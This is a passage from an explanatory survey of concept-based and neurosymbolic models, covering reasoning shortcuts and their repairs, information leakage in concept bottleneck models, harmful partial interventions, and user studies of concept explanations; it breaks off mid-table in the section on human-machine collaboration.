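People can sometimes see that symbols are wrong without any of these tools. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary networks with models written in Scallop. Like DeepProbLog, Scallop is a language that joins networks to logical rules, but it saves time by considering only the few most probable ways to reach each answer.

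In Pathfinder, one of their tasks, a model must decide whether a path connects two dots in a small image. The Scallop model's network marks where it detects dots and which neighbouring points are connected, and the rules use these marks to look for a path. The model was right about 73% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But when the researchers drew the marks over the images, the marks did not match the real dots and lines. The model had learned to signal its answer by either marking or not marking a single dot, in much the same place in every image.

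The researchers needed no concept labels to discover this, because each symbol marked a place in the image that anyone could inspect. They could not check the ordinary network this way because it produced no such marks. The readable intermediate output was a real advantage here, but only because someone compared it with the image.

Richards and colleagues also tested whether Scallop models were more dependable in other ways. One test altered the inputs slightly in order to cause mistakes, and measured the share of a model's accuracy that was lost. Ranges cover Scallop models with different settings:

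| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Scallop | Lost to attack, ordinary | Lost to attack, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98% | 99% | 8% | 5% |
| Sum of five digits | 28% | 96–97% | 99% | 10–11% |
| Everyday objects in photographs | 77% | 71–72% | 97% | 94–97% |
| Leaf species | 86% | 81–85% | 60% | 68–79% |
| Pathfinder | 73% | 73% | 71% | 97–99% |
| Spoken words | 86% | 85–88% | 66% | 81–87% |

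The Scallop models had a clear advantage in arithmetic, where the rule is exact and an ordinary network has to learn it from examples. They were easier to attack on leaves, Pathfinder and spoken words. The researchers link the weakness on Pathfinder to the shortcut, which is plausible because an attacker needs to flip only one dot. But they report no shortcut for leaves or spoken words, so something else may be responsible there.

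### What each repair rules out

Most repairs add a requirement to training, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* expresses several of them as extra conditions that a mapping must meet. Applied to the 27 mappings of the two-concept driving task, the conditions have very different effects:

| Added requirement | Mappings that fit | Of these, dangerous in the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
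| None | 27 | 15 |
| Both concepts correct in images with only a pedestrian | 9 | 3 |
| A second network can redraw the situation from the concepts | 6 | 4 |
| "Pedestrian" correct in every image | 4 | 0 |
| Correct decisions under the ambulance rule as well | 4 | 0 |
| Both concepts correct in every image | 1 | 0 |

The number of shortcuts left is a poor guide to safety. Redrawing leaves fewer mappings than labelling the images with only a pedestrian, but more of them are dangerous.

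**Concept labels** are the most direct repair. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, a million or more for 20 concepts, because a flexible extractor can learn the labelled combinations and still misread the others. A large vision model can do the labelling, but such models misidentify even some basic concepts. Choosing the labels well can reduce the number needed. *Constraint-Based Analysis* gives an example with four digits, in which 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one readings of the images fit these sums. Labelling the image of 0 leaves two of them, and also labelling the image of 1 leaves only the correct reading.

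**Extra rules** need no labels, but someone has to find a rule that is both true and useful. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a red and a green light cannot appear together. An extractor that reports a green light then cannot also report a crossing pedestrian as a red light, though it could still make that mistake if it left out the green light. If the training images show every combination except red with green, the new rule reduces the number of mappings that fit from 5,184 to 1,024. No rule can be added for digit addition because the rule of addition is already complete.

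**Training on several tasks at once** works if the tasks expose different mistakes. In the example with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, there were 60 readings. If the network must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 remain. If it must predict the product instead, 4 remain, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues write that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading, but that also requires the comparison. Developers need labels for every task. For the ambulance, they would need images from emergencies, each labelled with the right decision.

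**Reconstruction** requires a second network to redraw the input, which rules out the merged reading but not the swapped one. It is also hard to apply to real traffic, because 20 yes-or-no answers contain far too little information to redraw a street. Developers would first have to separate each pedestrian from the background, for example with hand-drawn boxes.

Less demanding methods encourage a model to use all its concepts about equally often, or to give slightly altered copies of an image the same concepts. Both discourage the model from merging concepts, but neither has been proven to reduce the number of shortcuts. Developers could also let the model learn its own symbols and rename them afterwards. Renaming would fix a model that has consistently swapped two concepts, but it can't separate pedestrians from red lights once the model has merged them.

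### A few labelled examples per concept

The most promising recent repair uses very few concept labels. In the method that Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept is its *prototype*. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

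p(concept c | x) = exp(−d²(x, c)) ÷ Σ exp(−d²(x, c′)), summed over all competing concepts c′

Here d is the distance between the image and the prototype. An image with a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "3" and 3 from the prototype for "5" gets probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 if these are the only options. Images without concept labels still train the network through the rule, but each correction now also depends on which labelled examples the image resembles.

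Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared this with a simpler use of the same labelled images, which was to train the extractor on them first and then continue as usual. The scores are average concept F1 for DeepProbLog:

| Task | No repair | Training on the labelled images first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

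On the first two tasks, the method needed only one labelled image per concept, while the simpler method also had more than 150 altered copies of those images. The prototypes clearly helped on MNIST-EvenOdd. On Kand-Logic, the simpler method did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from having labels.

Older repairs did poorly on MNIST-EvenOdd when applied to DeepProbLog one at a time. Reconstruction reached an F1 of 0.07, while encouraging even use of the concepts and labelling every 4 and 9 each reached 0.01. Combining the last two raised F1 to 0.96, as good as prototypes, but the same pair reached only 0.31 with the Semantic Loss. This comparison favours prototypes somewhat, because they had an example of each of the ten digits while the older pair had labels for two. On Kand-Logic, the F1 of prototypes fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42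 when two had none.

The results on real driving images are much weaker. People annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts. F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the reported spreads of 0.13 and 0.15 are large enough that the difference could be due to chance. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, which means the model was using many more of its concept values, though still mostly incorrectly.

A likely reason is that the method's guarantee doesn't fit street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as labelling every image of that concept, provided that images of the same concept lie close together and apart from the rest. Handwritten digits meet this condition, but two dashcam images that both contain a pedestrian may have little else in common. Prototypes still had one advantage on this task. As the researchers added more images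 without concept labels, the prototype model's concepts held up, while those of an ordinary model with the same 126 annotated images got worse.

In their overview of ten kinds of repair, Marconato and colleagues list four that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA: concept labels, prototypes, the pseudo-labels of abductive learning, and encouraging the model to use concepts evenly. None of the four removed all the shortcuts, and nobody had evaluated the other six on BDD-OIA. The overview advises developers who can't remove every shortcut to prioritize labeling the concepts that would be dangerous to confuse. A car may not need to identify the type of obstacle in its way, but it does need to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. In the two-concept version of the task, correct labels for the pedestrian concept alone would rule out all 15 mappings that endanger pedestrians.

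## Concept bottleneck models: information hidden in named concepts

Most reasoning shortcuts arise because developers train a model on labels alone. Developers with a larger budget can pay people to mark the concepts in every training image, then train the extractor to match those marks. But an extractor that always predicts "red light" correctly can still pass on information beyond whether there is a red light, which would violate the third premise, that nothing else passes between the parts. Researchers call this problem leakage and have studied it mainly in *concept bottleneck models*, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict the label from those concepts.

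### Identifying birds by their features

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no features, such as whether the wings are black. The extractor gives each feature a score, and the inference layer predicts the species from these scores, without access to the photograph. The inference layer learns from data how much each feature counts for or against each species, whereas people wrote the rule in the driving example.

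The two parts can learn in three ways. In *independent* training, the extractor learns to predict the features from photographs, while the inference layer learns to predict the species from the true features. In *sequential* training, the extractor learns first, and the inference layer then learns from the extractor's predictions. In *joint* training, both parts learn at once by minimising

label error + λ × concept error

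where λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues compared the three on birds and on knee x-rays, where the label is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 and the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The x-ray column shows the root mean square error, a typical distance from the true grade.

| Training | Species wrong | Bird features wrong | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|---|
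| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on x-rays. It also made the bird models less dependent on the background. In another test, the researchers gave each species its own kind of background in the training photographs and shuffled the backgrounds in the test photographs. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%.

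### Changing a concept to see what happens

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a chosen value to see how the label changes. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray can switch that concept off and get a new grade. Interventions also test whether a model uses its concepts as their names suggest. If it does, correcting errors in the predicted concepts should make the labels more accurate.

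Koh and colleagues simulated a perfect expert by copying the true concepts from the dataset. On x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten concepts were corrected, the independently trained model had the lowest error because its inference layer had learned from true concepts. A jointly trained x-ray model with a λ of only 0.01 became slightly less accurate when the researchers replaced its concepts with the true ones, because its inference layer had adapted to concept values that did not match the concepts' names well.

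A model's accuracy does not predict how well interventions will work. When Koh and colleagues gave the x-ray models a simpler inference layer, accuracy before intervention hardly changed, but corrections helped less, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

### How a correct concept can reveal the species

Suppose that four equally common species differ in two features, and that an extractor gives the concept "black wings" these values:

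| Species | Black wings | Long tail | Value for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.98 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.92 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.08 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.02 |

Rounding these values predicts whether a bird's wings are black with 100% accuracy. But each species has its own value, so an inference layer that receives only this number can identify the species every time. A person who knows only whether the wings are black would identify it correctly half the time.

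Joint training favours this arrangement because it lowers the label error far more than it raises the weighted concept error. If we measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the concept error averages about 0.05. With λ at 0.01, the setting that Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds 0.0005 to the total. The label error falls by 0.69, because the inference layer no longer splits its probability equally between two species.

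An intervention would expose the problem. Suppose a user sees a bird of species 2 and confirms that it has black wings by setting that concept's value to 1. The inference layer has learned that values near 1 mean species 1, so it now wrongly predicts species 1, even though the user only confirmed the model's own judgment that the wings are black.

### Measures of leakage

Researchers define leakage with *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the truth about a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it, Cⱼ the truth about another concept, and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the two usual definitions. A concept leaks information about the task if

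I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

and about another concept if

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the example, the true wing colour gives 1 bit about the species because it narrows four species down to two, while the model's value for wing colour gives 2 bits. The model's value also reveals the tail's length exactly, although the true wing colour reveals nothing about it, so 1 bit leaks between the concepts.

Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage for all the concepts together in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). They ask how much the model's values add about the label for someone who already knows every true concept:

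I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If "black wings" is the model's only concept, knowing the true wing colour leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and also knowing the model's value for that concept leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a simpler measure, which they adapted from earlier work:

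surplus accuracy = model's accuracy − best accuracy possible with the true concepts

A negative result counts as zero. The one-concept bird model has a surplus of 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points.

Both of these measures can miss hidden information. If the model also has the concept "long tail", the two true concepts together identify the species, so both measures give zero even though the value for "black wings" would still reveal the tail. The two definitions that examine one concept at a time would detect this. The information measures are also hard to apply because the model's values are continuous, so researchers can only estimate how much information those values carry, for example by training classifiers to extract it.

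### The first experiments

Two groups of researchers demonstrated leakage in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray models with only one concept each. As a benchmark, they predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept, which gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 using the true value and 0.44 using the jointly trained model, almost as good as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The model's value for that single concept therefore contained much of the x-ray information needed to predict the grade. Models with independent or sequential training stayed close to the benchmark, and the researchers suggested that independent training might be the only sound choice.

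Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. This evidence is weaker because, as they concede, such maps may not suit these models. The dataset also labels every bird of a species with the same features, so an extractor can learn to predict leg colour correctly by recognising the species from its other parts.

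Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that keeping the label out of the extractor's training does not prevent leakage. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They trained the extractor first, then trained an inference layer to predict odd or even from the extractor's two probabilities. The model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

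This happens because a probability reflects both whether an image is a 4 or a 5 and how closely it resembles one. These resemblances contain a lot of information about a digit's shape, which the inference layer learned to use. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with random, meaningless concepts, and the effect grew as they added more of them.

In another experiment, each example contained three hidden numbers, and the label indicated whether at least two of them were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of only two. Those two signs determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. Predicting the label from the two true signs alone gives an AUC of at most 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a jointly trained model scored 0.999. Its two named concepts also contained information about the third number, and each predicted that number's sign with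 an AUC of about 0.75. Giving the model a spare, unnamed value for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the spare value did not reliably learn to represent that concept.

### Leakage in newer designs

Later designs often give concepts even more room for extra information. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, deliberately letting it carry extra information about the task. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced separate scores for leakage about the task and leakage between concepts. Using this framework, they found that concept embedding models also leak information between concepts.

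Kalampalikis and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on small pictures of clothing, using eight broad concepts such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. Because the concepts are so broad, even a perfect predictor that knew only the true concepts would identify 60% of the items. A jointly trained bottleneck model identified 91%. When the researchers corrected its concepts, accuracy fell towards 60%.

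They removed the surplus by cutting connections in the inference layer. The score for "T-shirt" could then depend only on "tops", so it couldn't use small differences in the probability that a T-shirt is a shoe. Accuracy fell to 57%, just under the limit. This fix requires someone to specify which concepts matter for which label, which is much like writing part of a rule.

Many recent models are trained without concept labels. Instead, a language model writes a list of phrases that might describe the images, and a vision-language model scores how well each image matches each phrase. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the phrases with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or with terms from Roman law to test whether the phrases mattered. On a task with 100 kinds of object, models of a common type still reached more than 85% accuracy.

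This result arises because the extractor in these models multiplies the image's features by a table of weights, W₁, and the inference layer multiplies the output by another, W₂. The two steps are the same as multiplying once by the product of the tables. The model can therefore learn to classify the image features directly, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the extractor, which prevents the two tables from merging. Random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The model still reached roughly 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 1%, so much of its performance did not depend on meaningful concepts.

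### Closing the gap

According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), rounding every concept to yes or no before the inference layer receives it can prevent leakage but makes predictions less accurate. Rounding works in the four-species example because 0.98 and 0.92 both become "yes". Mahinpei and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when there are many concepts. They found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect.

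Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each value for predicting its concept but never penalises it for containing other information. In the worst case, a value could encode the whole image and still meet the objective.

Their *minimal* concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for the missing half. Each yes-or-no concept has two fixed targets, +3 for yes and −3 for no, and training minimises

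label error + β × concept error + γ × (distance from the target)²

where β and γ are weights. The penalty pushes the values for all black-winged birds towards +3, whatever their species. The model also adds random noise to each value, which blurs any small differences that remain.

To test the remedy, the researchers left some known features out of the concept set. They then estimated the percentage of uncertainty about those features that the model's values removed, beyond what could be inferred from the true concepts. A model without leakage would score 0%. The table compares ordinary networks, standard bottleneck models and minimal ones with the strictest penalty.

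| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, minimal | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple 3D shapes | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
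| Other animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Standard bottleneck models leaked almost as much as ordinary networks on four of the five tasks. The penalty removed all measurable leakage on the artificial images but very little on the everyday photographs. On birds, leakage fell by more than a third, from an already low level. The minimal models predicted concepts almost as accurately as the standard models, and interventions on those concepts were more reliable. Correcting many concepts in a standard model sometimes made its label predictions less accurate, while minimal models with a mild or medium penalty improved more than any other design tested.

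Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower label accuracy "should not be viewed negatively", because it shows that the model relies less on hidden information. This is easy to accept for birds, where accuracy falls by four percentage points, but harder for the robot-arm images. There, the label is the object's shape, which the chosen concepts barely reveal. The minimal model's predictions reflect that lack of information, but they are wrong three times out of four.

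### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that few people would want such a model. Concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every feature that will matter. For example, a model without the concept "scales" can't reliably identify reptiles from its concepts alone, so to be accurate it has to get the missing information from the image in some other way. On this view, developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

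Leakage is *benign*, in Espinosa Zarlenga's terms, if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that interventions change and a remainder that they leave alone. *Sufficiency* requires the remainders, R, to contain everything in the image X that is relevant to the label but missing from the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

*Localisation* requires the information about each named concept to be stored only in the part of the model that interventions change. Otherwise, correcting a concept would leave a second copy of the wrong information in place.

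To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training objective the label error that remains after someone has set every concept to its true value. The main test used an incomplete version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. It compared a model trained with this extra term, which had 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 concepts, with an independently trained model that had no unnamed values.

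| Measure | With 500 unnamed values | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept accuracy (AUC) | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Correcting concepts improved the leaky model too, and its accuracy was higher than the other model's throughout. Without the extra term, correcting concepts in models with this many unnamed values had almost no benefit. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of its top five with the concepts-only model. Two concepts-only models with different random starting points shared 4.5, and a leaky model without the extra term shared 2.0 with the concepts-only model.

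Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that many claims about leakage and interpretability are "unfalsifiable", because critics do not say which measure of interpretability leakage supposedly worsens. On the usual measures, the leaky model was as good or better. The criticism is a fair one to make of much of the literature, in which researchers often treat leakage as bad by definition. The results also show that interventions can be useful in a leaky model, which many researchers had doubted.

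The leaky model got 26 percentage points more species right than the concepts-only model, and most of that gain presumably came from its 500 unnamed values. Matching top weights show that it uses the named concepts in a similar way, but the experiments don't show how often the unnamed values decide the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if the concepts are incomplete. The second point seems wrong for a model that receives only rounded concepts, because its concepts and weights account for every prediction, including the mistakes, even when they aren't enough to determine the true species.

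Another experiment shows that a successful intervention doesn't prove that a model's answers depend only on its named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept labels in its training objective, picked 22 of its internal values, and trained it with the extra term as if those values were concepts. Intervening on them then improved the network's accuracy, and the values came to predict the matching concepts with an AUC of 0.81. The network had learned to respond to corrections, but the 22 values were not a bottleneck, so its answers could still depend on its other internal values.

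Espinosa Zarlenga sees a parallel with language models. Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to search a language model's internal values for features that respond to a single concept, and then change a feature to steer the model's output. They assume the rest of the network carries other information and try only to find where the concept is, and localisation is a formal version of this aim.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

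The extra training term covers only the case where a user has corrected every concept. In practice, a radiologist would correct only two or three. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examine these partial corrections. They call a set of corrections harmful if the average label error afterwards is higher than with no corrections.

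Verghese and colleagues prove that the error can rise by any amount even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, which are the two conditions for benign leakage. This can happen because the inference layer may have learned to compensate for the extractor's mistakes. Suppose a model estimates severity by taking an unnamed value and adding 2 if a bone spur is recorded. In some x-rays, the extractor always misses the spur, and the model has learned to make the unnamed value 2 higher in just those cases, so the total is right. If a doctor then adds the missing spur, the total is 2 too high.

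To measure the harm from corrections on bird data, they drew up 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected each model's concepts in 512 random orders. Without the extra term, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With it, the loss fell by 0.0019, as Espinosa Zarlenga's argument would predict. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model was at some point worse than before any corrections.

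To prevent this, the researchers added another penalty, which applies during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in error fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. That percentage counts any increase as harm, however small, and most of the remaining harm is slight. All three kinds of model identified about 78% of the birds. The two penalties made the concepts slightly less accurate, raising their squared error from 0.141 to 0.146.

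Corrections did more harm the less completely the concept set described the species. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument for allowing leakage is strongest when the concept set is incomplete, which is also when users' corrections are least reliable. Developers who allow leakage should therefore test the effect of making only as few corrections as users will make.

### When the rule goes wrong too

The bird models learned from concept labels, but some concept-based models learn both the concepts and the inference layer from task labels alone. In the digit and driving tasks, a reasoning shortcut had to fit a fixed rule. When the model also learns the rule, errors in the concepts and errors in the rule can cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call this a *joint reasoning shortcut* in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025).

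Their main example is to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Suppose the training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could read each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, and then subtract instead of adding:

| Pair | Reading | Difference | Sum odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | no |
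| odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | yes |
| even, odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | yes |

The model answers every training pair correctly, although it has learned neither the digits nor the rule. On the pairs missing from the training data, it outputs −1, which is not a valid answer. For this task with the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model also learns the rule.

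They do not count a consistent swap of two symbols as an error if the inference layer swaps them back. To score a model, the researchers first match each learned concept to the true concept it follows most closely. They then feed true concepts, translated into the model's symbols, to the inference layer and check its answers. The table gives F1 scores for a bottleneck model without concept labels:

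| Task | Labels | Concepts | Inference layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Objects in artificial scenes | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

On addition, which has no joint shortcuts, the model learned both the concepts and the rule almost perfectly. This fits the researchers' theorem, which extends the guarantee for tasks without shortcuts to models that also learn their rule. On the odd-or-even task, label scores were high even though nearly all the concepts were wrong. Another system, Deep Symbolic Learning, scored 0.94 on labels with a concept collapse of 0.80. This means it used only two of its ten digit symbols, as one would expect if it had learned only to tell odd from even.

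The researchers also trained models without the even–odd pairs and tested them on those pairs alone. With no concept labels, the bottleneck model's label score was 0.01. Labelling every concept raised it only to 0.40, because a model that reads the digits correctly can still learn a wrong rule that fits the training pairs. The score reached 0.97 only when they also trained the inference layer directly on true concepts and their labels, as in independent training.

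Other repairs helped less than they do when the rule is fixed. Bortolotti and colleagues tried requiring the model to reconstruct its input, to use its symbols evenly, and to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image. Only the last had a consistent effect, which was to stop the model from merging digits, but it did not make the concepts or the rule more accurate.

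## People working with concept explanations

Koh and colleagues tested interventions by copying the true concepts from a dataset. A doctor using such a model doesn't have the true concepts to copy, and may not notice a wrong concept or bother to correct it. Researchers have three main ways to test whether named concepts help people.

In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output. With the driving model, a participant might see a dashcam image with the concepts "red light, 0.9" and "pedestrian, 0.2", then guess whether the model will stop the car. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which the participant sees an input along with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer for an altered input. Because studies with people are slow, some researchers use language models as participants,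 but language models can predict the answer without using the explanation.

In *correction by intervention*, a person changes concepts that look wrong, and researchers check whether the model's label improves. *Joint accuracy* is the share of cases a person gets right with the model's help. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of people alone and of the model alone. A person can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, someone who predicts every answer the model gives may still accept its wrong ones.

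### Predicting what a model will do

Linear models are supposed to be easy to understand because they only add up weights. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 173 crowdworkers. Some worked with a linear model that gave each word in a hotel review a weight and used the total to judge whether the review was genuine or fake. Others worked with BERT, a neural language model.

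In training, participants guessed the model's verdict on a review, then saw the verdict. Most groups also saw the influential words highlighted. Everyone could edit the review and watch the model's confidence change. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews.

People who had seen the linear model's weights correctly predicted its outputs 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. None of four kinds of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of BERT's outputs either.

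The explanations did help people with another task, rewording a review to make the model less confident. One group had trained with highlights and a list of 40 telltale words, taken from a linear model that imitated BERT. In the test, they lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 percentage points, against 9.2 for people without explanations. They had learned some of the words that mattered, but couldn't work out the combined effect of all the words in a review. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

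Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. Their model, ECO-Concept, finds its own concepts in text, and a language model checks during training whether each concept can be put into words. The researchers recruited 24 people and used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts unaided, then predicted the model's answers while viewing an explanation.

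| Explanation | Beer reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Three other concept methods | 83.3–96.7% | 78.3–83.3% |

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that Sun and colleagues left the explanation visible during the test, while Arora and colleagues hid theirs because an explanation can give the answer away. Sun and colleagues' explanation showed how much each concept contributed to each possible answer, so participants could often find the model's answer by looking for the biggest contributions. Some rival methods also scored high even though people found their concepts less clear, which further suggests that much of the gain came from having the contributions on screen.

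The tasks also differed in how well people can do them. People are good at judging beer reviews and news topics, so they can often predict a competent model's answer by giving their own, but they are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews. The unaided score for ECO-Concept is not a clean baseline, because participants were classifying the texts at that stage and then saw the same texts again. The experiment shows that people can read this kind of explanation, but not that they learn from it how the model will classify a new text.

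*Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025) reports a similar success with logical rules. A program learned rules describing which questions a question-answering system gets right, and ChatGPT put them into words. For 16 of 20 questions, most participants correctly predicted whether the system would succeed or fail. But the researchers had chosen only questions that the rules classified correctly, and the majority result doesn't show how often individual participants were wrong.

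A more demanding task is to work out which features a model relies on. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave this task to 240 people. Those who simply compared images with the model's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations.

### How many concepts people can handle

The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 crowdworkers to predict a model's answer using 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images for each possible answer. People in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph. The interface added up the corresponding weights for each of four kinds of scene, and the scene with the highest total counted as their prediction.

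| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking every concept correctly led to the model's answer, so the shortfall of about 35 percentage points came from people's mistakes in recognising concepts. Scores varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, so the concept groups' small lead over example images is weak evidence of any advantage.

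Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on participants' stated preferences. When participants saw how accuracy improved with longer explanations, 82% chose one with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Participants recognized concepts less accurately as the number rose, but their prediction accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because one missed concept matters less among 32 than among 8. Developers who are debugging a model might accept more concepts.

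### Correcting the model or probing it

A user may change a concept to fix a mistake or just to see what happens. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recorded both behaviours in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve dermatology experts each used a bottleneck model to judge whether ten photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. Separately, 104 lay people played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Half of them had an accurate model and half had one that misread some cards. All the experts and 52 of the lay people could change concepts with sliders.

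The researchers counted a change as a correction if the person moved a concept's slider only once and set it at or near one end. They counted every other change as an adjustment, which usually meant the person was probing the model.

| Participants | Corrections | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 48 | 45 |
| Lay people, accurate model | 11 | 73 |
| Lay people, inaccurate model | 72 | 87 |

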